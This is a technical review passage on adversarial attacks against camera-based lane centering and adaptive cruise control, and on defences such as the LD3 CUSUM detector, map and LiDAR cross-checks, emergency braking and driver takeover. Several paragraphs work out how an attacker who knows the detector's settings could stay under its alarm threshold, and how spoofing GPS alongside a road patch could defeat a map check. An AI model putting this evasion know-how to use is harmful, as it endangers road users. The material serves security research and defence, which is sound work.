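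LD3 calculates the car's offset from the lane centre twice, once from the position estimate and the map, and once from the detected lane lines. At each camera frame, 20 times a second, it takes the absolute difference between the two offsets, subtracts an allowance of 0.6 m, and adds the result to a single CUSUM total. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 0.1 m. Any difference above 0.7 m therefore triggers an alarm immediately, so the test acts almost like a limit on a single frame. In normal driving the difference always stayed below 0.6 m.

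The evaluation used 562 attacks on four recorded drives, 344 on local roads and 218 on highways. LD3 detected every attack and raised no false alarms. The car's average displacement at the alarm was below 0.5 m, and the car never reached the lane line before the alarm. SAVIOR, the physics-based detector that did well on drones, was only slightly better than random guessing on the same drives. On one winding local drive, its bicycle model was wrong by 1.08 m on average within one second, which is farther than the car must move to leave its lane.

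The perfect scores came from recordings of normal driving. The researchers calculated how the attack would have moved the car and added that movement to the measured lane offsets, so the camera images never showed a car off-centre. They also ran LD3 in a simulator and on a car-sized test vehicle at 2 and 4 m/s, with similar results, but the test vehicle got its lane lines from a map instead of a camera. A 25 km night drive produced no false alarms. If it took about half an hour, it only shows, with 95% confidence, that there are fewer than six an hour.

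An attacker who knows the settings can hold the gap at 0.6 m indefinitely. If the CUSUM total is at zero, the gap can reach almost 0.7 m for a single frame, which is about enough to touch the lane line. An attacker who times this for a moment when the lane detector is off by its average error can raise the limit to as much as 0.99 m, and a rare large error raises it to 1.29 m. These limits are below the goals the study sets for the attacker, 1.3 m on local roads and 1.9 m on highways, but they don't keep the car inside its lane.

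After an alarm, the car brakes at 4 m/s² and stops in its lane. It must still locate the lane while braking, even though either localization or lane detection is wrong. LD3 combines both in a Kalman filter, giving less weight to the source that has recently placed the car further from the lane centre. If s₁ is the sum of recent offsets measured by localization and s₂ the same sum for lane detection, localization gets an uncertainty proportional to √(s₁/s₂) and lane detection one proportional to √(s₂/s₁), each mixed with the source's own uncertainty estimate.

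The weighting is essential. When the car braked but kept steering by localization alone, more than 75% of the attacks on one highway drive still succeeded, although LD3 had detected them all. With the weighting, every car stopped inside its lane, and only four of the 562 crossed the line before stopping.

### Reversing the comparison

A road patch attacks lane detection instead of localization. This is fairly harmless to a self-driving car that steers by localization, because the mismatch between the detected lanes and localization triggers an alarm and the car stops. The researchers tested LD3 against such an attack, and the car stopped safely. A car with automated lane centering steers by the detected lane lines, so localization would have to serve as the reference.

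LiDAR-based position estimates seem suitable in principle as a reference for checking detected lanes. The study found that they are largely independent of lane markings and speculates that buildings, roadside layouts and signs matter more, so a patch on the road should barely affect them. But several other parts of LD3 would have to change to use them.

The alarm settings are too loose. In the recorded drives, the false position and the car's real movement have opposite signs, so the gap between them is the sum of their sizes. In one example, a displacement of 0.36 m was enough for an alarm. With a road patch, the car follows the false lane and its measured offset from that lane stays near zero, so the gap is only as large as the drift. In the slow drift, the gap takes 2.4 s to reach 0.7 m, and the car reaches the highway lane line after 2.5 s. On a local road, the car reaches the line after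 moving only 0.285 m, so the alarm would come far too late.

Tighter settings require smaller errors in normal driving. The gaps of up to 0.6 m occurred with localization accurate to centimetres, so most of the error probably came from lane detection or the map, and a better position sensor alone would not solve the problem. Part of the error may change slowly along the road. If so, a check could test how fast the gap grows instead of how large it is.

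The rule for deciding which source to trust could also favour the wrong one. When a patch steers the car, lane detection places it near the centre of the lane, while localization correctly shows a growing offset. If the average offsets are 0.05 m and 0.4 m, the rule assigns localization eight times the uncertainty it assigns the false lane. Tests would be needed to determine whether the car recovers before it crosses the line.

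Ordinary cars lack the equipment to position themselves accurately within a lane. Without LiDAR matching or correction signals, satellite positioning is typically wrong by a few metres, which is more than the distance from the lane centre to the line. Inertial sensors smooth the estimate over short periods but don't remove a steady error.

### Road shape from a coarse map

A coarse position is much more useful for establishing the shape of the road than the car's place within the lane. If a map gives the road's curvature κ_map, the car can compute

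r(k) = v·ω(k) − v²·κ_map(k)

This check repeats the earlier comparison of command and motion, but with the map's curvature instead of the commanded curvature. The residual is the lateral acceleration beyond what the road requires, which the accumulation tests need. None of its inputs come from the camera. A position error of a few metres along the road hardly matters except where a bend begins or ends. Lane changes would trigger the check, so it would have to allow for those that the driver signals.

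The map's accuracy limits this check. Suppose a public map marks the road with points 100 m apart, each with an independent sideways error of 1 m. The curvature calculated from three neighbouring points has an error of √6 / 100², or about 0.00024 per metre, which at 29 m/s is 0.21 m/s². The slow drift adds only 0.24 m/s², so the check could not reliably detect it. Summing over time would help little, because the map error stays the same along that stretch. The published patch would be much easier to catch on a highway, since its speed implies about 1.8 m/s².

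In *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks* (2024), Sato, Wang and colleagues present LaneGuard, a detector that combines low-quality localization with publicly available maps to detect attacks that lead a car out of its lane. They describe it as the first detector for such attacks that uses a map.

A map used to check detected lanes has to be made before the drive. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* describes roadside interference that can distort a map the car builds while driving.

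The patch doesn't affect a stored map, but the car uses GPS to select the stretch of road from that map. An attacker who controls both the patch and the GPS signal could therefore defeat the check. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* excludes simultaneous attacks for a similar reason and leaves them as an open question. It argues that they would be very hard to carry out, because an attacker can't predict where false GPS signals will succeed against a system that combines several sensors, and so can't know where to put the patch. That protection is weaker in a car that relies mostly on GPS.

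### LiDAR, detailed maps and other traffic

LiDAR can detect lane lines directly because paint reflects the laser differently from asphalt. A patch designed to look like dirt to a camera may not affect a laser the same way. But the published patches are wider than the lane, so they cover the real lines and carry redrawn copies. If the copies reflect less laser light than road paint, the LiDAR would not detect the lines along the patch. The car could treat it as a warning sign when the camera detects a clear line that the LiDAR does not, though worn or wet paint might produce the same mismatch.

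In 2021, Sato and colleagues considered LiDAR too expensive for checking detected lanes, because units for automated driving cost $4,000 or more. LiDAR was common in robotaxis but not in cars with lane centering. Prices have since fallen a great deal, so cost is a weaker objection now.

Sato and colleagues considered high-definition maps, which record individual lane lines, the more feasible option. The carmaker would have to survey every road and keep the data current, which is slow, expensive and hard to extend to a whole country. After roadworks, an outdated map does not match correctly detected lane lines, which causes false alarms where the driver is busiest. Errors in the car's estimated position and heading and ordinary mistakes by the lane detector also cause mismatches. Sato and colleagues leave open how to detect an attack without too many false alarms.

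At that time, lane-centering systems generally did not use such maps, and Tesla had called them a "non-scalable approach". GM's hands-free Super Cruise is an exception, because it works only on roads mapped in advance. A cross-check adds little cost where a carmaker already maintains such a map, but it protects only the mapped roads.

Neighbouring traffic could serve as a reference on any road. In the slow drift, the car moves 0.47 m to the left in two seconds, so vehicles that keep to their lanes all appear to move to the right relative to the detected lines. A shift in one vehicle would be weak evidence, because drivers wander within their lanes, but several vehicles shifting the same way at once would be suspicious. Radar or LiDAR would have to measure the vehicles' positions, because a camera network that misdetects the lanes may also misplace the vehicles.

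In the scenario chosen for the road-patch studies, the victim has at least five seconds of clear road ahead, or 145 m at 29 m/s, so no vehicle in its lane is close enough to serve as a reference. Vehicles in adjacent lanes might still be close enough. Using other vehicles as a reference seems to be untested against road patches, and it offers no protection on an empty road at night.

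## How limits, emergency braking and drivers performed together under attack

A second source of evidence can show that a car is following a false lane, but detecting this helps only if it leads to a safe response. On a highway, the published road patch moves the car to the lane line in about 0.9 s. The car can warn the driver, steer along the last trusted path, slow down, or stop in its lane.

### How long each response takes

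Suppose a patch turns the steering wheel at the full 0.25° per control step at 29 m/s, which causes a lateral jerk of 9.1 m/s³. After d seconds the system recognises the attack and turns the wheel back at the same rate. The car keeps drifting until the wheel has passed through the centre and the sideways speed has fallen to zero. By then it has moved about

y = 1.94 · 9.1 · d³

This gives 14 cm for a delay of 0.2 s, 48 cm for 0.3 s and 1.1 m for 0.4 s. To stay inside the lane line, the car must start correcting within about a third of a second, or six camera frames.

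| Response | Time it needs | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warn the driver | Roughly 0.4 to 1.7 s for attentive drivers, longer for others | The driver is watching the road |
| Steer along the last trusted path | A few control steps to begin | The path dates from before the attack |
| Slow down | Several seconds to have much effect | Traffic behind can react |
| Stop in the lane | 7.3 s and 105 m from 29 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² | The car knows where its lane is until it stops |

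Only switching to a trusted path works fast enough against the published patch, and the newest path is usually the wrong one to use. If a test needs 0.7 s to detect a slow drift, every path from those 0.7 s is already bent. The system has to use an older path and estimate the car's current position from speed and yaw rate. The earlier estimate for stored lane lines puts the error on a straight road at about 0.18 m after two seconds, so an old path can guide the car for that long but not through a full stop.

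Braking doesn't steer the car back to its lane, and at a fixed steering angle, one second of braking at 4 m/s² from 29 m/s reduces lateral acceleration by only about a quarter.

A warning can be enough when the car drifts slowly. In the earlier example with 0.24 m/s² of extra lateral acceleration, the alarm sounds 1.8 s before the car reaches the line.

Waiting for more evidence also leaves less distance to brake. *AdROD* (2026) describes a defence for object detectors and tests it on a simulated approach to a stop sign with an adversarial patch. One version runs continuously. The other switches on only after the tracked sign has been missing for several frames, and this delay uses up more of the braking distance at higher speeds. Sahu and colleagues suggest that a car could switch to a backup controller when their image-based detector fires, but they leave this to future work.

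### Injected errors in six highway scenarios

Chen and colleagues tested limit checks, emergency braking, a simulated driver and a learned backup controller on openpilot 0.9.7 in the MetaDrive simulator. The car cruised at 50 mph on a dry highway and caught up with a slower vehicle from 60 or 230 m away. In the six scenarios, the vehicle ahead

- kept a constant 30 mph,
- sped up from 30 to 40 mph,
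- slowed from 40 to 30 mph,
- braked suddenly from 30 mph to a stop,
- kept 30 mph while another vehicle cut in, or
- changed lanes, leaving a second vehicle ahead at 30 mph.

The researchers changed the network's outputs directly, by amounts taken from earlier patch studies, without showing it any patches. The speed attack began when the vehicle ahead was less than 80 m away. It added 10 m to the estimated distance, then 15 m once the true distance fell below 25 m, and 38 m once it fell below 20 m.

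Once the car reached the patch area, the steering attack changed the desired curvature by 3%, which Chen and colleagues equate with up to 10° of steering. Three per cent of an ordinary bend's curvature would barely change the car's path, so the percentage probably refers to a wider range. If the 10° is measured at the steering wheel, the bicycle model gives about 2.2 m/s² of lateral acceleration at 50 mph, which is within the ISO limit of 3 m/s².

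A mixed attack combined the two. Each attack ran ten times for every combination of scenario and starting distance, or 120 runs per set of safety measures. Without any attack, 12 of 120 runs ended in an accident, ten of them in the sudden-braking scenario. With an attack and no safety measures, all runs ended in an accident.

The safety measures worked as follows:

- Limit checks blocked acceleration commands outside openpilot's permitted range.
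- Automatic emergency braking (AEB) acted on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. At 50 mph it braked at 90% force below 5.9 s and at full force below 2.3 s. It was either off, fed with the false distance, or fed with a correct distance from an independent sensor.
- The simulated driver braked after a collision warning, an unexpected acceleration, a cut-in, speeding, or a gap shorter than a vehicle. The driver steered back to the lane centre after a lane departure warning or when a line was less than 0.5 m away. Every reaction came 2.5 s late, the conventional figure.
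- A learned controller, a small recurrent neural network, predicted the throttle and steering from the last 0.2 s of driving. A CUSUM test added up the differences between its commands and openpilot's, and the learned controller took over when the total passed a threshold.

The table shows the share of runs in which each set of measures prevented an accident.

| Safety measures | Speed attack | Steering attack | Mixed attack |
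| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver, limit checks | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, limit checks, AEB with false distance | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, limit checks, AEB with independent sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |
| AEB with false distance | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| AEB with independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Learned controller | 33% | 40% | 23% |

With 120 runs per cell, differences smaller than about 13 percentage points could be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the ten repeats of each set-up resemble each other.

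### Why the sensor behind the brakes mattered

In speed attacks, the same emergency braking logic prevented every accident when it received the correct distance and 19% when it received the false one. When the attack makes the gap look longer, the estimated time to collision also increases, so the brakes act late or not at all.

The measures had similar results against steering attacks, and none prevented much more than half of the accidents. Emergency braking helped even though it doesn't steer. Chen and colleagues explain that the car often accelerated towards the vehicle ahead, which triggered the brakes and stopped the car before it left the lane. The road-patch studies assume a clear road, where the brakes would have nothing to react to.

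The table has no row for limit checks alone, but adding them to the driver made little difference against speed or steering attacks, since both work mostly through commands that the limits allow.

### Conflicts between the driver and the brakes

In mixed attacks, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver with limit checks and emergency braking prevented only 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that emergency braking had the highest priority in their simulator and overrode the driver, although most accidents in mixed attacks were lane departures, which call for steering.

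This can't be the whole explanation, because the lowest rate with a driver, 38%, came from the runs with limit checks and no emergency braking. The paper doesn't explain that drop, which is too large to be chance if the runs are independent.

Part of the conflict arises because the simulated driver keeps the steering angle fixed while braking, whereas a real driver can brake and steer together. A car could also allow both at once if the emergency system controlled the brakes and the driver kept control of the steering.

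### Reaction time and road grip

Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with other reaction times, using only the driver:

| Reaction time | Speed attack | Steering attack | Mixed attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 s | 53% | 78% | 71% |
| 1.5 s | 55% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.0 s | 55% | 58% | 68% |
| 2.5 s | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| 3.0 s | 43% | 53% | 61% |
| 3.5 s | 42% | 40% | 53% |

Against steering attacks, drivers prevent many more accidents when their reaction time falls from 1.5 to 1.0 s, which is about how long a patch needs to move a car to the lane line. But a driver who takes 3.5 s to react still prevents 40% of the accidents. That would be impossible if every attack took the car out of its lane in a second. Either many of the injected attacks were slower than the published patch, or the driver was already reacting to something else, such as the vehicle ahead.

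The simulated driver may also have been unusually watchful. In four of the six scenarios, openpilot came within 0.5 m of a lane line without any attack, and that distance is one of the triggers for the driver to steer.

Steering attacks were much harder to stop on very slippery roads. With a driver, limit checks and emergency braking that used the false distance, the prevention rate for these attacks was 47% on a normal road, 46% with half the friction and 18% with a quarter of the friction, as on ice. For speed attacks, the rate fell only from 51% to 43%.

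### The learned backup controller

Of the measures tested, the learned controller comes closest to a consistency check with an automatic response. It prevented only 23% to 40% of accidents, even though it received correct sensor data during the attack, which real cars may not have.

Under speed attacks, the system prevented nearly all forward collisions, but the car left its lane in 66% of runs. The comparison of commands may well have worked, but the car then depended on a controller that often failed to keep it in its lane. Chen and colleagues don't report how quickly the CUSUM test fired, or how often it fired without an attack, so the detector and the controller can't be judged separately.

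### What injected errors leave out

Injecting errors into the network's outputs skips the hardest part of a physical attack, which is to keep misleading the network as the car moves. The timing is also artificial, since the false estimate jumps from about 35 m to 58 m when the true distance falls below 20 m. The test for sudden jumps in distance, described earlier, would catch this attack, but the study did not include such a test.

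All the runs were simulated, with a driver that followed fixed rules. The rates are therefore most useful for comparing measures, and are weak evidence of how often real drivers would prevent an accident.

### Closing on the car ahead with permitted commands

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a more gradual speed attack in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*. They altered the camera images so that openpilot 0.8.9 overestimated the distance to the vehicle ahead. The attack uses malicious software in the car to change the images, so it requires more access than a printed patch.

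In the CARLA simulator, the car drove at 60 mph and started 75 m behind a vehicle travelling at between 35 and 50 mph. When the lead vehicle travels at 35 mph, the gap shrinks by 11 m per second, and if openpilot holds its speed, the car hits it after 6.7 s without any unusual command. Braking at 0.8 m/s² from the start would prevent this. Once the gap is down to 18 m, avoiding a collision takes 3.5 m/s², the most that openpilot may request. A limit check would not block anything here, because the error is a missing brake command.

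Over 1,000 runs, the attack always caused a collision when no safety measures were active. With limit checks and a simulated driver, it succeeded in 82.6% of runs, whether emergency braking was off or used the same altered images. With emergency braking on an independent camera, it still succeeded in 48.7%. The brakes came on in all of these runs, but often too late. Zhou and colleagues attribute the delay to the gradual change in the car's motion.

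Independent braking performed much worse here than in the study by Chen and colleagues, which reported 100% prevention. The two studies used different simulators, openpilot versions, speeds and braking thresholds, and the published results don't show which difference matters most. An independent sensor clearly helped in both studies, but only the later one supports relying on it alone.

Zhou and colleagues recorded the commands that the image attack had produced and replayed them directly, without altering the images. With correct images available to the emergency braking system, the attack's success rate fell from 82.6% to 34.5%. Most of the danger therefore came from misleading the brakes and the cruise control together.

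The simulated driver also watched the camera picture on the car's display and reacted when the alteration became visible enough. At the default sensitivity this made no difference, but a driver who noticed an average change of 1% cut the attack success rate to 20.4%, and one who noticed 0.5% stopped every attack. When 30 people watched recorded videos, none said they would take over at the two faintest settings.

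### Tests on a Lexus and on recorded drives

Zhou and colleagues also tested the attack on a 2020 Lexus NX running openpilot 0.8.9. With the Lexus parked 10 to 50 m behind another car, openpilot overestimated the distance by 16.2 m on average. On the road, they ran two copies of the network side by side and altered the images for only one, which overestimated the distance by 15.3 m on average.

For a full test, they built a mock car from plastic pipe, attached a picture of a car's rear, and moved it with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus approached from 50 m away with its cruise speed set to 28 mph. Without the attack, it slowed down and followed the mock car at about 5 mph. With the attack, it hit the mock car even though its emergency braking system activated. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 s before the impact.

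This is stronger evidence than a simulation because a production car carried out the commands. But a frame of plastic pipe probably reflects radar far less than a real car does, so the Lexus's own braking system may have performed worse than it would in traffic.

On 200 recorded highway clips, the attack caused an average error of 4.9 m in the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead. The attack had the most effect at close range, where there is least time to react. The average error was 18.7 m when the vehicle ahead was less than 20 m away and 3.7 m when it was more than 80 m away.

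Adding a simulated radar reduced the error but did not prevent collisions. Openpilot blends the radar and camera distances into one estimate, so part of any camera error always remains. A consistency check, which Zhou and colleagues did not test, would compare the two distances and raise an alarm when they differ by 15 m. It could raise false alarms in ordinary traffic, where radar can also lose a vehicle or lock on to the wrong one.

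End-to-end planners show a similar weakness. When Bouzidi and colleagues simulated patches on nearby vehicles, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions, and the planners never left the road. For one planner, the share of scenarios with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

### How quickly drivers take over

Driver reaction times measured in cars with lane centering vary widely around the 2.5 s used in these simulations. Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested 20 people on Phoenix highways at about 65 to 70 mph (*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*). While the participant's hands were off the wheel, a safety driver in the passenger seat triggered a sudden drift towards the shoulder.

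The 18 drivers with usable videos reacted after 0.42 to 1.44 s. All of them regained control, although several crossed the lane marking with one wheel. They reacted faster when the car gave a warning. Practice can't explain the faster reactions, because the warned drift always came before the unwarned one. These results are a best case, since the safety driver triggered drifts only when the participant was attentive and the road was clear.

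Drivers did much worse on a bend. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, tested 32 people in a driving simulator whose lane centering let the car run wide into the oncoming lane. They based this scenario on road tests with Volkswagen and Tesla systems, in which the warning appeared only after the car had crossed the centre line. None of the drivers kept the car in its lane. Steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 s, partly because drivers first had to put their hands back on the wheel.

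Other studies report longer times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that ask the driver to take over. One analysis it covers gives an average takeover time of 2.72 s, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 s. Reports from four manufacturers of real cars average 1.14 s. Most distributions have a long tail of slow drivers, so a system designed for the average would give many of them too little time.

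The danger can also continue after the driver takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, most of them in cars using the manufacturer's own system. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision then fell below its lowest value from the five seconds before the switch-off. Among takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 s after the switch-off. These figures suggest that a car should keep emergency braking ready well after the driver takes over, though they don't measure reaction time, because most drivers acted without a warning.

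Wang and Zhou also reviewed 323 cases of rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, the vehicle in the video was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or appeared inconsistently. A check on the distance estimate could therefore be useful even without an attack.

An alarm from a lane-position check would also nearly always mean an ordinary fault rather than an attack, so the response has to suit ordinary faults. In heavy-traffic tests of production cars, AAA's *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) reports inadequate lane centering every 11.3 miles, or about twice an hour.

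The car's design also affects what happens when the driver corrects the steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver steers within the lane, while GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop centering the car. If a road patch creates a false lane, a system that stays on could steer back towards it as soon as the driver relaxes, while one that switches off leaves the steering to the driver, who has to notice that it has done so.

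Frequent warnings do not necessarily make drivers less attentive. *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) covers 354,768 miles of assisted driving over 14 months. Drivers responded quickly to attention reminders and takeover alerts and showed no sign of getting used to them. Unnecessary braking is a more serious problem. In a second experiment by Paula and colleagues, the simulated car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 drivers failed to override it with the accelerator, although the researchers had explained the system to half of them beforehand.
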